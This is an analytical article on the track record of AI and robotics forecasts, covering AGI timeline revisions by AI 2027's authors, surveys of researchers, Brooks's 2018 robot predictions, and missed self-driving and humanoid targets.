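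Some parts of the scenario were too slow. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion, according to Todd. AI's contribution to AI research had lagged furthest behind the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that it was five months ahead. Their estimate shows how quickly a grade can change, but it covers one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the overall grade.

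### How Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates

AI 2027 did not forecast that AGI would probably arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland believed about AI timelines, as far as records allow.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
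| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on a 30% chance he gave to 2040, and his 2030 referred to a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, both men clearly brought their dates forward by decades, then pushed them back by two to four years during 2025, in Lifland's case partly because of corrections to the project's model. The dates came forward again in 2026, and the project's November update suggests Lifland's median has moved forward by several years.

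If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to guess whether their next revision will be earlier or later. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. He has said he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks before the 2022 revision. The later changes went in both directions, which is a better sign, but they also show that a date from this group can shift by four years in seven months.

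The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post got the 2025 delay wrong because they compared an old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a newer figure of a different kind. If a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and less in each later year, the mode is 2027. But the chances add up to only 37% by the end of 2029, so the median, the year by which the total reaches 50%, is after 2029. A reporter who compares that mode with the median the forecaster gives a year later will find a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

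The same four papers also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings. The Guardian, the Mirror and the magazine Inc implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. In fact, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

### What the surveys of researchers measure

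The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to automate all occupations only by 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants got the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but similar groups of experts still gave dates 69 years apart for what sounds like nearly the same event.

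*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for "all occupations" to the need for economic deployment as well as ability. Respondents may have read the question that way, but it was only about when occupations would be *automatable*. Perhaps they thought of today's AI getting better when they read "every task", but of surgeons and plumbers when they read "all occupations".

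These dates also depend on analysts' judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

A later round of the survey, from December 2024, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for every task moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. About 10% of those invited responded, leaving 1,580 people after screening, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The date for all occupations had been 2164 in 2022, so it became 66 years earlier in about two years, too large a change for the forecasts to have been very firmly held.

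Most respondents are new in each round, so changes between rounds don't necessarily show individuals changing their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) is an exception because the 2019 survey it reports on included researchers who had also taken part in 2016. They pushed their date back from 2062 to 2076, while newly contacted researchers gave 2060, close to the answer from 2016.

"Every task" presumably includes physical ones, so the 2042 forecast is closer to one for AGI and capable robots together than to one for AGI alone. Yet it is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast, which covers only cognitive work and comes from a more recent survey. A group with consistent views couldn't expect the harder milestone first. The two surveys had different respondents and question formats, and these differences evidently affected the dates more than whether robots were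 included.

In an October 2026 survey, 103 researchers gave much earlier dates. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is easier than matching people on all of them. The poll was small and online, and 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The results suggest that researchers still don't agree on what AGI means, but they are only weak evidence that researchers' dates have moved since 2024.

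### Brooks's predictions from 2018

The longest public record of robot forecasts is the set of dated predictions Brooks published on January 1, 2018. He thinks they have held up well but that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

| What he predicted | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models took off in 2023 |
| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to it in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
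| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 markets in late 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that carries a package from a vehicle through the front door | Not before 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |

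Brooks's AI prediction was partly right, since large language models are a form of deep learning. The date he predicted for a taxi service in a single city looks seven years too late to anyone who has used the service. Brooks replies that the prediction has not really failed, because the cars still rely on people.

Most of the other predictions were hard to get wrong. A prediction of "not before 2025" fails only if the technology arrives earlier, and stays correct even if it never arrives. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that people who expected these robots sooner were mistaken, but not that his dates are accurate. For example, he predicted that package robots would not be in use before 2028, and he now doubts they will be in use this decade.

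He has also been too cautious about how fast a working technology can spread. In January 2026, Waymo operated in five cities and had promised five more that year, and he thought it was unlikely to reach 50 before 2028. Waymo has since tripled its number of markets, but it would have to more than triple it again in 2027 for his forecast to fail. He admits he missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by 2018 and 582 times by 2026. He calls that growth, 38% a year, very high for a complex technology. Elon Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids would require growth of about 154% a year.

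### What "self-driving" came to mean

In 2018, "self-driving car" meant a car that would take its owner anywhere without a driver or further human input. People now use the term for taxis that serve particular areas and can request advice from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals. But they sometimes requested a person's confirmation that it was safe to go, and so many sent requests at once that waiting cars blocked junctions.

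Brooks's prediction about taxis still stands under the old meaning but failed years ago under the new one. The old meaning is stricter, which is convenient for Brooks because he is grading himself, but it is also the one people had in mind when he made the prediction. Forecasts of humanoids will run into the same problem. If a home robot does the laundry while a remote worker handles the difficult shirts, people will disagree about whether the forecast has come true. Any forecast meant for grading should specify how much remote help is allowed.

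### What robot makers promised

Executives have a much worse record than Brooks. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those has come true, even late. Some might count under a looser definition, but they would still have missed their deadlines.

Tesla also missed its 2025 targets for driverless taxis. The company started in Austin with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each. In October Musk said there would be 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said the number would only double, to about 60. He also wanted to expand to six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them. Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had promised.

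Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had only just entered production in late 2026, and Tesla kept that year's robots in-house. Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids from all makers can be checked long before 2036, because reaching it through steady growth would require the world to make about 140,000 in 2027 and 355,000 in 2028. Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, but Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million worldwide that year.

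In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that many leaders of humanoid companies thought their industry was overhyped. One compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

Some robot forecasts have been too low. Morgan Stanley has more than tripled its January forecast of humanoid shipments from China in 2026. People seem to have overestimated what robots would be able to do, but not always the number that companies would build.

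A fair comparison between AI and robot forecasts has to use similar forecasters. AI executives were a few months to a year late on short-term forecasts, while most of the car executives on Brooks's list missed by years. This supports discounting a robot maker's date more heavily than an AI company's. But nobody has scored a large group of independent robot forecasts as Todd and Epoch AI did for AI forecasts. Tesla's missed targets for taxis are not enough reason to add several years to the Metaculus forecast for household robots.

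### Why a good record may not carry over

Hardly any ten-year forecasts have reached their target dates. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061 as the date for machines that could do every task, so nobody can check that forecast for decades. Kokotajlo's median of 2027 will be one of the first serious AGI forecasts to be tested, though even a well-calibrated median is too early half the time.

Short-term forecasts are a poor substitute for testing long-term ones, because their accuracy often doesn't show which long-term forecast is better. According to Epoch AI, people in the AI Digest survey who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about how much those scores matter,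 which is much of what Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed about in 2025.

A group's bias can also reverse. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts because of a common view that the field had repeatedly been over-hyped. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of researchers and concluded that the experts as a group had got the pace of progress "just right". Yet a similar group, surveyed at the end of 2024, was wrong about mathematics by almost 30 years. Anyone who now moves every AI date earlier to correct for recent errors is assuming that the next error will be in the same direction.

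People also forget, or never publish, many of their bad forecasts. In 2018, Brooks nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200. He sensibly left it out because he knew little about the subject, but this also spared him a bad miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review, partly avoids this problem by grading every prediction it makes for the following year. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Grading every prediction is honest, but the score is hard to interpret because anyone can raise it by making safer predictions.

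Forecasters influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland was helping to develop. Lifland had moved his own median to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Learning from colleagues is reasonable, but five similar forecasts from people who talk every week may provide little more information than a single forecast.

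Correcting forecasts for past delays is risky over ten years, even when the correction is based on real data. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. If AGI takes between one and three times as long as he predicted, as happened with the AI executives' short-term forecasts, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That is still within the decade, but the correction comes from predictions about the next few months, when companies often already had the next model in training, and nobody has comparable advance knowledge of AI in 2035.
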